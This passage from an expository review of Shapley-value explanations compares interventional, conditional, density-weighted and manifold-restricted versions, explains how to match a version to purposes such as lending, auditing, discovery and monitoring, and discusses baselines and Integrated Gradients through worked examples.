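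*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* speeds up the calculation with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial data sets. TabPFN can make predictions for a new table without further training, so there is no need to fit a model for each coalition. On abalone data with eight features, its forecasting error was 3.3% lower than that of the best earlier method, and the calculation took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, though the times are only roughly comparable because they come from different kinds of hardware. With seven abalone measurements, whose average correlation was 0.89, the error was about 1.14, compared with 8.68 for the interventional values.

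TabPFN did much worse on a wine data set, where the model being explained was a random forest, whose output changes in steps. The paper describes TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regression in such cases, but it reports an error of 0.129 to 0.145 for TabPFN with separate regressions and 0.071 for regression with random forests. The interventional values had an error of 0.145, so on these data some versions of TabPFN were no closer to the conditional values than a method that ignores the dependence between features.

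The 2023 comparison had already recommended regression models similar in form to the model being explained, such as trees for a random forest. It advises assuming a particular distribution only when one knows it almost exactly, and otherwise using such a regression or a generative method. Regression takes longer to set up but then explains each new case quickly, while methods that draw samples are quicker to set up but slower for each case, so the better choice also depends on how many predictions need explaining.

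## Versions that keep the interventional inputs plausible

The interventional version runs the model on splices that resemble no real case, and the conditional version gives credit to features the model never uses. Some researchers have tried to avoid both weaknesses by overwriting the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but giving implausible splices less weight or leaving them out.

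They were reacting partly to a method of deception. In 2020 Slack and colleagues built classifiers that decided by race alone for real people but switched to a harmless column when they detected a splice. Interventional explanations are computed largely from outputs on splices, so they gave race no credit. Frye and colleagues pointed out that even without deception, these explanations depend on outputs that training did not control. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives a two-feature example in which the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, such as a curve, and interventional attributions therefore reveal nothing about how the model treats other real cases.

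### Weighting outputs by density

Yeh, Lee, Liu and Ravikumar proposed in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* to multiply each output of the model by the density $p$ of the input that produced it, which measures how common such inputs are. Their value function, called Joint Baseline, is

$$v_{\text{JB}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}),$$

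where $x'$ is a baseline. A variant averages over many baselines. A splice with a density near zero contributes almost nothing, unless the model's output there is enormous.

They derive Joint Baseline from a list of properties. Most are familiar, such as linearity, symmetry and the dummy property, but they apply to the model and the density together. The dummy property, for example, requires a feature to receive zero only if neither the model nor the density depends on it. Another property limits how much changes to the model in sparse regions can affect the value function. If two models satisfy $|f_1 - f_2|\,p \le \epsilon$ everywhere, their value functions may differ by at most a constant times $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the models may differ by 1 where the density is 0.01 and by 100 where it is 0.0001. Joint Baseline satisfies this property because its value is the model's output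 times the density, so its values for the two models differ by $|f_1 - f_2|\,p$. The conditional version fails because it divides by the density of the known values, which magnifies any change to the model near a rare value.

Yeh and colleagues prove that no other value function has all the properties on the list, but one of those properties is hard to defend. Linearity in the density requires $v(S)$ in a half-and-half mixture of two populations to be the average of its values in the two. However, if we know that someone is 80, and most 80-year-olds in the mixture come from the first population, a forecast should give that population more weight.

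The other difficulty is that Joint Baseline explains the product $f \cdot p$ instead of the prediction. Its attributions add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics give an example with two independent standard normal features and the model $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$. The density is proportional to $e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2}$, so the product is proportional to $e^{-x_2^2/2}$, and $x_2$ gets all the credit even though the model uses only $x_1$. Similarly, a lending model's probabilities of default and repayment always sum to 1, but they do not get opposite attributions, because the two products sum to $p$ instead of a constant.

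For the exact copy, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline and $(1,1)$ as the explained input, both mixed inputs have probability zero. The value is therefore 0 for every coalition except the full one, where it is $1 \cdot \tfrac12$. Each feature gets 1/4, as in the conditional version. The two attributions sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, but this is a coincidence of the numbers in this example.

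### How Joint Baseline did in tests

To estimate the density, Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to tell real rows from splices. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns an input probability $D$ of being real, the density is proportional to $D/(1-D)$. They limit $D$ to between 0.01 and 0.99 for numerical stability, so even an impossible input gets a small weight, and the weights of the most and least plausible inputs differ by a factor of at most 9,801.

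In their main experiment, they imitated the deception by training a network on census data to predict income, with a built-in bias toward one sex. Then they retrained it to reverse its dependence on sex for implausible inputs only. It still made the same prediction for over 99% of test cases. The interventional attribution for sex turned negative, the conditional one fell by more than half, and the Joint Baseline one fell only slightly.

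The result for the interventional version confirms what Slack and colleagues found. The comparison with the conditional version is less fair than it looks. The researchers altered the analyst's regression model, which one of the two conditional methods relies on, but did not try to alter the density classifier that Joint Baseline relies on. Someone who could tamper with the analyst's tools might fool either method.

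They also explained a network that classifies photographs and tested the explanations by removing the highest-ranked pixels first. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better.

| Output measured | Joint Baseline | Plain baseline | Conditional (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output times density | 0.207 | 0.270 | 0.348 |
| Model output alone | 0.549 | 0.504 | 0.556 |

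Joint Baseline did best on the product it was built to explain. The plain baseline did best on the model itself (bottom row), which is the relevant result for someone who wants to explain the classifier. Training the density classifier for Joint Baseline took 74 seconds, against 2,976 for the conditional method's regression. But each explanation took about 1,800 seconds with any of the three methods, so the training time saved is less than the time needed for two explanations.

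Yeh and colleagues had another reason to avoid the conditional version. They prove that the regression with the lowest error on its training rows is the one that averages matching rows, so a very flexible regression has the problem with unique values that Sundararajan and Najmi described. They simulated this with the model $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ and a third, independent feature that the model ignores, which they set ten standard deviations above its mean in the explained case. Even with 100,000 rows, a regression gave the third feature more credit than the two used features received on average. Joint Baseline gave it little credit with only ten rows. The proof is about a regression that memorizes its training rows, which a test on fresh rows would reveal, and few analysts will need to explain a value ten standard deviations out. Still, the example is a reason to be wary of conditional attributions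 for outliers.

### Averaging only over a plausible region

Taufiq and colleagues, two of whom had written the case for the interventional version with Janzing, wanted to explain $f$ itself. They choose a region $Z$ of plausible inputs and define

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \;\big|\; (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\bigr],$$

which they call ManifoldShap. To compute it, we overwrite background rows with the known values as usual, discard every splice outside $Z$, and average the model's outputs over the rest. (They define it for any causal diagram, and this is the form for a program's inputs.) Because the average covers only the surviving splices, the result stays on the scale of the predictions. The attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for cases in $Z$.

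The region usually consists of all inputs whose density exceeds a threshold. Since densities vary greatly between data sets, Taufiq and colleagues choose what share of the data the region should contain, such as 99%, and set the threshold to match.

Their robustness result is simple to prove. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, then every $v_Z(S)$ differs by at most $\delta$, because it averages only outputs from inside $Z$. An attribution averages differences between two of these values, so the attributions for the two models differ by at most $2\delta$, however the models behave outside $Z$. No such limit holds for the interventional, conditional or Joint Baseline versions. Taufiq and colleagues use the average prediction to show this for the first two. If a model's output rises by a million for one case in a thousand, the average prediction rises by 1,000. But those rare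 cases are real, and someone might want the explanation to reflect them.

They also prove that no other average of the model's outputs with this robustness is closer to the interventional average. The distance between the two distributions equals the share of splices that the region excludes, so it grows as fewer splices are plausible.

The explained input must itself lie in $Z$, because otherwise no splice lies in $Z$ when all features are known. This rules out some of the cases people most want explained. In Frye and colleagues' simulation, a detector flagged 1% of the points as outliers, and a region containing the most typical 99% of the data could exclude all of them.

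### The copied feature again

In the example of a feature and its exact copy, $f = x_1$ and the set of possible inputs is $Z = \{(0,0), (1,1)\}$. We explain $(1,1)$. If only $x_2 = 1$ is known, we discard draws of $x_1 = 0$, which give $(0,1)$, and keep draws of $x_1 = 1$, which give $(1,1)$. So $v_Z(\{2\}) = 1$, whereas the unrestricted interventional value was 1/2. The other three values stay the same. Both features get an attribution of 1/4, so the Dummy property is lost, since $f$ doesn't depend on $x_2$. Once the impossible splices are discarded, $x_2$ determines $x_1$, which is also why the conditional version credits the copy.

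No choice of value function can fix this. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same outputs on all real cases, so any method that uses only those outputs gives both models the same attributions. The Dummy property requires zero for $x_2$ in the first model and zero for $x_1$ in the second. Both features would then get zero in both models, but their attributions must sum to 1/2. When two features are exact copies, no method can therefore satisfy the Dummy property, produce the correct sum and avoid relying on impossible inputs all at once.

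Taufiq and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that if a model ignores a feature but the region depends on it, another model that agrees everywhere in $Z$ may use that feature, so giving it zero attribution would be misleading. They prove that the Dummy property holds when $Z$ is a box (a separate range for each feature) that always includes the unused feature's values. But a box cannot exclude an implausible combination of values that are each plausible. If it contains some people who have never married and some husbands, it also contains never-married husbands. The guarantee therefore does not cover regions that solve the original problem by excluding such combinations.

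With a correlation of 0.96 instead of 1, the inputs $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ each make up 1% of the data. The explanation of $(1,1)$ now depends on the share of the data that the region must contain:

| Version | Credit of $x_1$ | Credit of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.50 | 0 |
| Restricted, at least 99% of the data | 0.50 | 0 |
| Restricted, at least 97% of the data | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.26 | 0.24 |

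A region with 99% of the data has to include the mixed inputs, while one with 97% can leave them out. The credit jumps because there are only four possible inputs. With continuous features it shifts gradually in the same direction. Taufiq and colleagues saw this with two normally distributed features and a region that held 99% of the data. The unused feature's credit was near zero at low correlations, and at a correlation of 0.99 it was distributed almost exactly as in the conditional version.

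### How the restricted version did in tests

Their first experiment used the model $f = x_1$, with a feature correlation of 0.85, and an altered model that adds $5x_2$ outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. They counted how often each version ranked the unused $x_2$ above $x_1$ in 500 explanations.

| Version | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
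| Restricted | 4% | about 10% |
| Conditional | more than 30% | (not stated) |

For the conditional version, the linear formula predicts a share of $\arcsin(0.85)/\pi$, or 32%, so that figure follows from the definition, not from estimation error. Counting it as an error assumes that credit belongs to the inputs a model reads. For people who hold that view, the 4% is the trade-off for protection against the altered model. The results were similar with up to 500 features, all with pairwise correlations of 0.9. The interventional version put the wrong feature first in over 90% of cases, and the restricted version put the right one first in over 80%.

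The region must not be too small. When $x_2$ was close to the sine of $x_1$, regions containing 90% or 85% of the data kept the unused feature's credit closer to zero than the conditional version did. With 80%, the credit was no longer centered on zero.

Taufiq and colleagues then repeated the deception on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida and on crime figures for American communities. Their classifier used only race inside $Z$ and only added columns, which were correlated with race, outside it. The interventional, conditional and Joint Baseline versions (the last averaged over many baselines) ranked an added column first more often than race. The restricted version ranked race first in most cases and gave the added columns attributions of exactly zero.

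Two features made this test easier. The researchers used the same $Z$ to build the deceptive classifier and to explain it, so the restricted calculation never used the altered part of the classifier. A real auditor would have to guess where the deceiver had drawn the boundary. The exact zeros also suggest that the region did not account for the link between race and the added columns. In the Florida data, an added column could be 1 only for African American defendants. If the region had excluded the impossible combinations, the column would have revealed race and received credit.

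### What the user has to choose and check

Defining the region for the restricted version requires a model of the data, which the user also has to check. Kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every row, becomes accurate with enough data, but its squared error shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-4/(4+d)}$ for $n$ rows and $d$ features. Halving that error takes about 11 times as many rows with 10 features and more than 11,000 times as many with 50. For larger problems, Taufiq and colleagues suggest a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate similar data. It gives a lower bound on the density, so the region tends to be too small.

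An approximate density may be good enough, since the restricted version uses the density only to check whether an input is above the threshold. In a test with 50 features, the researchers stopped the autoencoder's training at different points. The explanation ranked the right feature first 79.9% of the time after 10 rounds, 80.2% after 200, and 81.0% with the exact density. Joint Baseline, which uses the density value itself, never exceeded 17.5%. These data were normally distributed with a single cluster, though, and real data with several groups and mixed feature types would be a harder test.

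Density also depends on the scale used for each feature. Replacing income with its logarithm changes which inputs have the highest density, and so can change the region and the attributions, even if the model gives everyone the same prediction as before. The interventional and conditional versions don't have this problem. A classifier that separates real rows from splices avoids it in principle, because the ratio of two densities does not depend on the scale, but the classifier's boundary depends on how the analyst made the splices.

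Strong dependence also makes the average less reliable. If only 2% of splices fall inside the region, 100 background rows leave about two outputs to average. The analyst can keep drawing until enough splices fall inside, but each one then takes 50 draws on average. It helps to record how many splices are kept for each coalition, because the counts show which attributions depend on only a few rows.

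Nobody appears to know yet whether these versions help the people who read explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight kinds of Shapley value with the help of fraud analysts, but left out those that keep inputs on the data manifold. The researchers thought the generative models and assumptions those versions rely on were often incompatible with systems that must respond within milliseconds.

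## Matching the version to the purpose of the explanation

Analysts still have a choice to make after restricting the splices to plausible ones. In 2020 one group of researchers took the faults of the two main versions as a reason to doubt Shapley explanations in general, while another proposed choosing the version to suit the purpose of the explanation.

### Two reactions to the same faults

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues call the choice a "catch-22". Interventional explanations rely on splices, while conditional ones need an additional model of the data and depend on which features are listed. Their example is a model of three features, A, B and C, where C is an exact copy of B. An analyst can rewrite it as a model of A and B alone without changing its predictions on real data, but the conditional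 credits change.

Suppose A and B are independent, each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the model multiplies them. When all features are 1, the credits must add up to 3/4.

| Features listed | Credit of A | Credit of B | Credit of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.375 | 0.375 | |
| A, B and C | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

Adding C, a copy of B, raises A's credit, and B and C together get less than B got alone. If B is a person's sex and C is a harmless-looking column that always matches it, two auditors of the same model could report different numbers for sex. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are a poor general solution to measuring feature importance and recommend methods designed for specific uses.

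Chen and colleagues replied the same year, arguing that each version is meaningful in the right setting. The interventional version is "true to the model", and they prefer it for most explanations because most people want to understand a particular model. The conditional version is "true to the data", which suits people who use a model to learn about the world. According to the online review *Shapley Explanations*, Grömping had made a similar point in 2007 about dividing a regression's explained variance among its features.

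Matching the version to the purpose of the explanation answers the objections that apply to only one version. Kumar and colleagues also describe problems that remain when the features are independent. The two versions agree in that case, so choosing between them can't solve those problems.

### Loans

For the "true to the model" case, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values under each version. They then set up to ten features to their average values, one at a time in ranked order, and measured how far the predicted log odds of default fell (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment). Following the interventional ranking lowered the log odds much more.

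The measure favors the interventional version by construction. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a linear function of the inputs, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly its interventional credit. Changing the features in order of this credit, largest first, therefore gives the greatest possible fall at every step.

A small example shows how the conditional ranking can do worse at picking which features to change. Let the log odds be $2x_1 + x_3$, with standard normal features. The model ignores $x_2$, which has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. For an applicant with the values $(1, 1, 0.8)$, the interventional credits are 2, 0 and 0.8, and the conditional credits are 1.1, 0.9 and 0.8. Setting the top two features in the interventional ranking, $x_1$ and $x_3$, to their mean of 0 lowers the log odds by 2.8. Doing the same with the top two in the conditional ranking,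 $x_1$ and $x_2$, lowers them by only 2, because changing $x_2$ has no effect.

Chen and colleagues attribute their result to the fact that changing an unused feature has no effect on the output. The experiment therefore shows only that the two rankings differ enough to matter on real loan data. It also relies on the assumption that an applicant wants to know what happens if she changes an entry and leaves the rest alone. The interventional version is right by definition for that question, but the experiment provides little evidence about which version she needs if her question is different.

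### Genes

For the "true to the data" case, Chen and colleagues used gene activity measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Biologists want to know which genes determine how a patient responds to a drug. To know in advance which genes mattered, the researchers simulated the response as the summed activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus random noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of its coefficients and sets many of them to zero, and ranked the genes by average absolute Shapley value.

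Both rankings beat a random list, which would contain about four true genes in its first hundred. Up to each position in the list, the conditional ranking contained more of the true genes than the interventional one.

This happens because a Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Suppose one gene affects the response and its close neighbor doesn't. If the Lasso keeps the neighbor by chance, the interventional list leaves out the true gene, while the conditional list includes both. The conditional list also includes both when the Lasso has kept the true gene, and the neighbor is then a false positive. In this experiment the benefit of recovering true genes outweighed the harm from added false positives.

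Chen and colleagues found that changing the model can also spread the credit. An Elastic Net adds a penalty on the squared coefficients, which spreads weight across correlated genes. They found about as many true genes with its interventional values as with the Lasso's conditional values. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas estimating the matrices for the conditional values took six hours. The Elastic Net is therefore the better choice for a linear model with many correlated features. The researchers left open whether the same holds for non-linear models.

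Apart from noise, all causes of the simulated response are among the 1,000 genes, and the response does not affect any of them. Neither condition may hold in a real experiment. For example, a gene might become active because the drug is killing the cell. That gene would predict the response very well and rank high in a conditional list, even though its activity is a consequence of the response.

### Questions and the versions that answer them

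Chen and colleagues tested two purposes, but a single purpose can involve questions that need different versions.

| Purpose | Question | Suitable version |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a refusal | Which entries on the form moved the score? | Interventional |
| Explaining a refusal | What should the applicant change? | Neither |
| Debugging | Which inputs does the model react to? | Interventional, with a check on the splices |
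| Auditing | Does the model use the protected trait as an input? | Interventional |
| Auditing | Do predictions vary with the trait? | Conditional, or a direct comparison of groups |
| Discovery | Which features carry information about the outcome? | Conditional, if the model is accurate |
| Discovery | Which features cause the outcome? | Neither, without causal knowledge |
| Monitoring | Does the model respond to its inputs as before? | Interventional, with fixed background data |
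| Monitoring | Do the inputs still fit together? | Conditional, with the original distribution |

### Explaining a refusal

For a model that predicts default from loan amount, income and savings, *Shapley Explanations* contrasts two questions an applicant might ask: what would happen if she resubmitted the form with a different income, and what would happen if she earned more. If she regularly saves part of her income, earning more would also raise her savings, but changing the income on the form would not. The first question is about the model, and changing its inputs answers it. The second, like the question about another degree in the salary example, requires causal knowledge that neither version provides.

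The interventional version does tell her which entries moved her score away from the average. The lender still has to decide which group of applicants supplies that average. But she can't read the credits as advice, as a small example from Kumar and colleagues demonstrates. The model has one feature with a standard normal distribution:

$$f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2.$$

The average output is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ gets a score of 2, so the feature's credit is 2 in either version. She may conclude that a higher $x$ would raise her score, but 2 is the maximum, and any change in $x$ would lower it.

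They also consider a model that multiplies independent features with averages of zero, where every feature gets the same share of the output, whatever its value. At the input $(10, 0.1)$ the product is 1, and each feature gets 0.5. Raising the second feature by 0.1 doubles the output, whereas raising the first by 0.1 increases it by 1%. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs a method that searches for changes leading to approval, preferably ones she can make.

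### Debugging

Developers usually want to know which inputs the model uses. If a model for reading X-rays relies on a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on the image, its predictions will fail at other hospitals. The interventional version gives the mark credit only if the model uses it. The conditional version would also give the mark credit if the model ignored it but used something correlated with it, and removing the mark would then not change the model's predictions.

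Interventional credits can still come from erratic model outputs on splices, as in the simulation with known outliers. To check a surprising credit, a developer can run the model on the splices behind it and see whether those splices resemble possible cases.

Kumar and colleagues list four questions a developer might have: whether someone made an error in processing a feature, whether the model relies on spurious correlations, whether it has inappropriate biases, and whether adding or dropping a feature would make it more accurate. They think Shapley values can help start such an investigation but do not directly answer any of the four. Retraining the model without the feature answers the last question more reliably than either version.

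Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Passi and Jackson watched project managers declare a model useful because the features it ranked highest matched their intuitions. These findings are a good reason to choose the version before seeing the results, since someone who sees both explanations may pick the one that looks more sensible.

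### Auditing for proxies

An auditor may want to know whether a model directly uses a protected trait, such as sex or race. The conditional version can mislead the auditor by giving credit to a trait the model doesn't use, or by making a biased model look better than it is. *Shapley Explanations* illustrates the second problem with an example from Merrick and Taly, in which a moving company's model decides by gender alone, and gender is correlated with lifting ability. At a correlation of 0.8, lifting ability could get 40% of the credit, like the unused feature in the earlier linear example, and the auditor would conclude that it explains a large part of the decision.

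The interventional version shows only how the model uses the trait's own column, so it misses dependence on the trait through proxies, as it did in the census experiment. A conditional credit would reveal that dependence, but the size of the credit varies with which features are included.

A simpler measure avoids that problem. If $Z$ is the trait, the difference

$$\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Z = z] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

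is how far a group's average prediction lies from the overall average. It is also the trait's contribution in the conditional version when the trait comes first. An auditor can calculate it by averaging the predictions for one group, without modeling any other features, and it stays the same however many columns are on the list.

Both versions of the Shapley value are based on average predictions, though, so both can give a protected trait zero credit even when the predictions depend on it. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model uses only $x_1$, which takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often. The protected trait is $x_1^2$, so it is either 1 or 4. Its interventional credit is zero because the model doesn't use it. Its conditional credit is also zero because, for either value of the trait, positive and negative values of $x_1$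 are equally likely and cancel out. But predictions for one group lie twice as far from the average as predictions for the other.

Mougan and colleagues suggest instead training a second classifier, which they call an inspector, to guess a person's group from the credits of all the other features. By their definition, the model treats the groups differently if the inspector does better than chance. A model can fail this test even when its predictions have the same distribution in both groups, if one feature favors the first group and another favors the second by the same amount. Using American census data, they trained a model to predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes. An inspector given only the predictions could not tell Asian from Black respondents (its area under the ROC curve was 0.502, where 0.5 is chance). An inspector given the credits reached 0.677.

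A positive result needs careful interpretation, because the credits reflect any difference between groups in the features the model uses, even when there is good reason to use those features.

The researchers also ran their test with both versions on four census tasks, using a linear model and a linear inspector. The areas under the curve for the two versions differed by about one millionth or less, according to the comparison reprinted in Ferrara (2026), *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*.

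But this doesn't help much in choosing a version. In a linear model, both kinds of credit are weighted sums of the same features, so a linear inspector can usually extract the same information from either, even when individual people's credits differ a lot. The inspector's coefficients are more informative, because they would normally change if the credits did. On the income task, the coefficients for the two versions differed by at most 0.00002, apart from one reversed sign that looks like a misprint. The two sets of credits must have been almost identical, which is surprising for correlated features such as age, marital status and family relationship. Either correlation moved very little credit in this model, or the software's setting for correlated features had no effect, and we can't tell which from the published numbers.

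For other models, the choice of version can decide the result of the test. Suppose the model is $f = x_1$, $x_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$, and a person's group depends only on the part of $x_2$ that $x_1$ cannot predict. The predictions then have the same distribution in both groups. The interventional credits are $x_1$ and 0, so they contain no information about the group. The conditional credits are $x_1 - 0.4x_2$ and $0.4x_2$, so an inspector can work out both features from them, and therefore the group. With the conditional credits, the test would report unequal treatment by a model that ignores everything related to group membership. The interventional version is the better choice for this test.

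### Scientific discovery

Scientists looking for features that carry information about an outcome can use conditional credits if the model predicts well, as in the drug survey. These credits don't establish that a feature causes the outcome. A feature can also get credit because it shares a cause with the outcome, because the outcome influences it, or because it helps to interpret another feature.

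*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives an example of the last kind. Doctors measure a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. In the simulated data, 15% of patients have diabetes, which raises glucose by 40 units. Each gram of carbohydrate at breakfast raises it by 0.4 units. The amount of carbohydrate is independent of diabetes and averages 60 grams. The table gives a perfect model's conditional credits, in percentage points, for two patients who both have a glucose reading of 134.

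| Carbohydrate at breakfast | Probability of diabetes | Credit of glucose | Credit of carbohydrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 g | 0.2% | +1 | −16 |
| 20 g | 99.9% | +51 | +34 |

Breakfast accounts for the first patient's high reading but not the second's, so diabetes is the likely explanation for the second. The model is right to use carbohydrate, and the credit carbohydrate gets correctly describes what we learn from it. But someone who saw only that large breakfasts get negative credit could conclude that they protect against diabetes.

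Statisticians call this collider bias. Diabetes and breakfast both influence glucose, so once we know the glucose level, evidence for one is evidence against the other, even though the two are unrelated in the population. The interventional version still gives the large breakfast negative credit, because the perfect model's output falls as carbohydrate rises.

To avoid this, Martin and Haufe replace the marginal contribution of a feature $X_j$ by

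$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome. We observe the feature itself but imagine setting the features in $S$ by hand. If someone set a patient's glucose artificially, the reading would say nothing about diabetes or breakfast, so carbohydrate gets zero credit in every coalition. Glucose keeps its credits of 1 and 51 points. The credits therefore no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. They describe the relation between each feature and the outcome and do not divide up a prediction.

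In a second simulation, the features were glucose, long-term blood sugar and BMI. The conditional version gave a high BMI negative credit for diabetes, although BMI raised the risk in the simulated data. The new formula gave it positive credit. Martin and Haufe also tried to predict the level of one protein in real measurements of eight, using a known diagram of which ones influence which. High levels of a protein called PKC went with slightly higher levels of the target, but its conditional credits were mixed or negative, while its new credits were slightly positive. Nobody knows the correct credits for these proteins, so this result is weaker evidence than the simulations, where the researchers knew the causes.

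The new formula needs a causal diagram of the data, which the researchers assume includes every common cause. It also requires two fitted models for each feature and each coalition, which limits it to a few features. For 1,000 genes, a conditional ranking is more realistic, but biologists should treat it as a list of candidates for experiments.

### Monitoring a deployed model

After deployment, the true outcomes often arrive late or never. A bank learns only after months or years whether a borrower has repaid. Attributions are available at once, and Mougan and colleagues mention that their inspector has the advantage of not needing outcomes.

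To find out whether a model responds to its inputs as it did at launch, a team can compute interventional credits for a fixed set of cases with fixed background data. These credits change only if the model does. Conditional credits can also change when the population changes. If the correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the team updates its estimate, the credits of the model $f = x_1$ at the input $(1,1)$ shift from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.2, although the model still gives the same prediction.

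Conditional credits based on the original distribution can reveal a different kind of fault. Suppose a controller uses the first of two thermometers, whose standardized readings had a correlation of 0.99 at launch. The first gets stuck at its average value of 0, while the second correctly reads 2. The controller's output is 0, which looks normal, and both interventional credits are 0. The conditional credits are −0.99 and 0.99 because the readings contradict each other. An alarm on the difference between the thermometers would be a simpler way to catch the fault, but someone would have to think of comparing them in advance.

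## The many Shapley values: choosing a baseline or background data

A lender can use interventional Shapley values to tell an applicant which entries on her form lowered her score, but it still has to choose what to compare those entries with. It could use a single reference case, everyone who applied, or only the people who got a loan. Different choices can give different main reasons for the same refusal.

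### One model, many games

Shapley's theorem gives one answer for each game, but as Sundararajan and Najmi object, an analyst can turn the same model into many games. Besides the conditional version, they consider Baseline Shapley, which takes the value of every absent feature from one baseline $x'$:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

Random Baseline Shapley averages this value over baselines drawn from some distribution. With the distribution of the data, it is the interventional version.

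Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show how much such games can differ. They adapt the moving-company example of Datta and colleagues, with a hiring rule that outputs 1 for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. In their invented data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, 10% are women who don't, and none are women who lift well. The table gives explanations of the output of 1 for a man who lifts well. Merrick and Taly calculated the first four rows, and the last follows from the formula for Baseline Shapley.

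| Source of the absent values | Gender | Lifting | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional on the known features | 0.028 | 0.472 | 0.50 |
| Whole rows of the data | 0.050 | 0.450 | 0.50 |
| Each column separately | 0.075 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| One baseline, a woman who lifts poorly | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

Each row of the table satisfies the four classical properties for its own game. The sums differ because the reference prediction ranges from 0 to 0.5. Gender and lifting ability play the same role in the rule, but lifting gets nine times as much credit when whole rows of data are the background. Being a man hardly distinguishes this applicant, since 90% of the applicants are men, but only half of the applicants lift well.

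### Jumps or a straight line

Even with a fixed baseline, there is more than one way to get from it to the explained input. Baseline Shapley switches each feature to its actual value in one jump and averages over all orders. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, moves all features together along the straight line between the two points:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

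The derivative measures how fast the output changes with feature $i$ at each point on the line. Tree models have no useful derivatives because their output changes in steps, so the method doesn't work for them.

Integrated Gradients also extends the Shapley value. Suppose we cut each feature's change into $m$ small steps, treat every step as a separate player, and add up the Shapley values of each feature's steps. As $m$ grows, these sums approach Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth.

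Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley differ even on the function $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(5,1)$, where the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, $x_2$ is the smaller variable and alone determines the output, so Integrated Gradients gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. With Baseline Shapley, raising the first variable leaves the minimum at 0, and raising the second brings it to 1. Each variable comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

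Sundararajan and Najmi report Baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this example, but these don't follow from their definition. Dropping an absent variable from the minimum, instead of setting it to zero, gives those values, with $v(\{1\}) = 5$ and $v(\{2\}) = 1$. This is another game for the same function, in which $x_2$ gets a negative attribution because adding it lowers the minimum from 5.

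### What singles out the single-baseline method

Sundararajan and Najmi wanted a uniqueness theorem about models instead of games. They prove that Baseline Shapley is the only attribution method, given a model, an input and a baseline, that has the following properties:

- Linearity and the Dummy property, both applied to the model.
- Symmetry: if the model treats two features alike, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.
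- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's unit or zero point, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change its attribution.
- Demand monotonicity: raising a feature never lowers its attribution if it never lowers the output.
- Efficiency: the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.

Their statement for models leaves out efficiency, but the older theorem it is based on includes that property. Efficiency is necessary because a method that assigned zero to every feature would satisfy all the other properties.

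The proof reduces the problem to one of sharing costs in economics, where Friedman and Moulin showed in 1999 that only one method has these properties. Scale invariance lets us shift and flip the features so that the baseline is zero and no input value is negative. If the model's slopes are bounded, adding a steep enough linear function makes the output non-decreasing in every feature, as a cost should be. The model is then the difference between two cost functions, and by linearity its attributions are the differences between their cost shares.

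Replacing demand monotonicity with proportionality singles out Integrated Gradients instead. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the input values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 for $x_1$ and 36 for $x_2$, the same five-to-one ratio as the inputs, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

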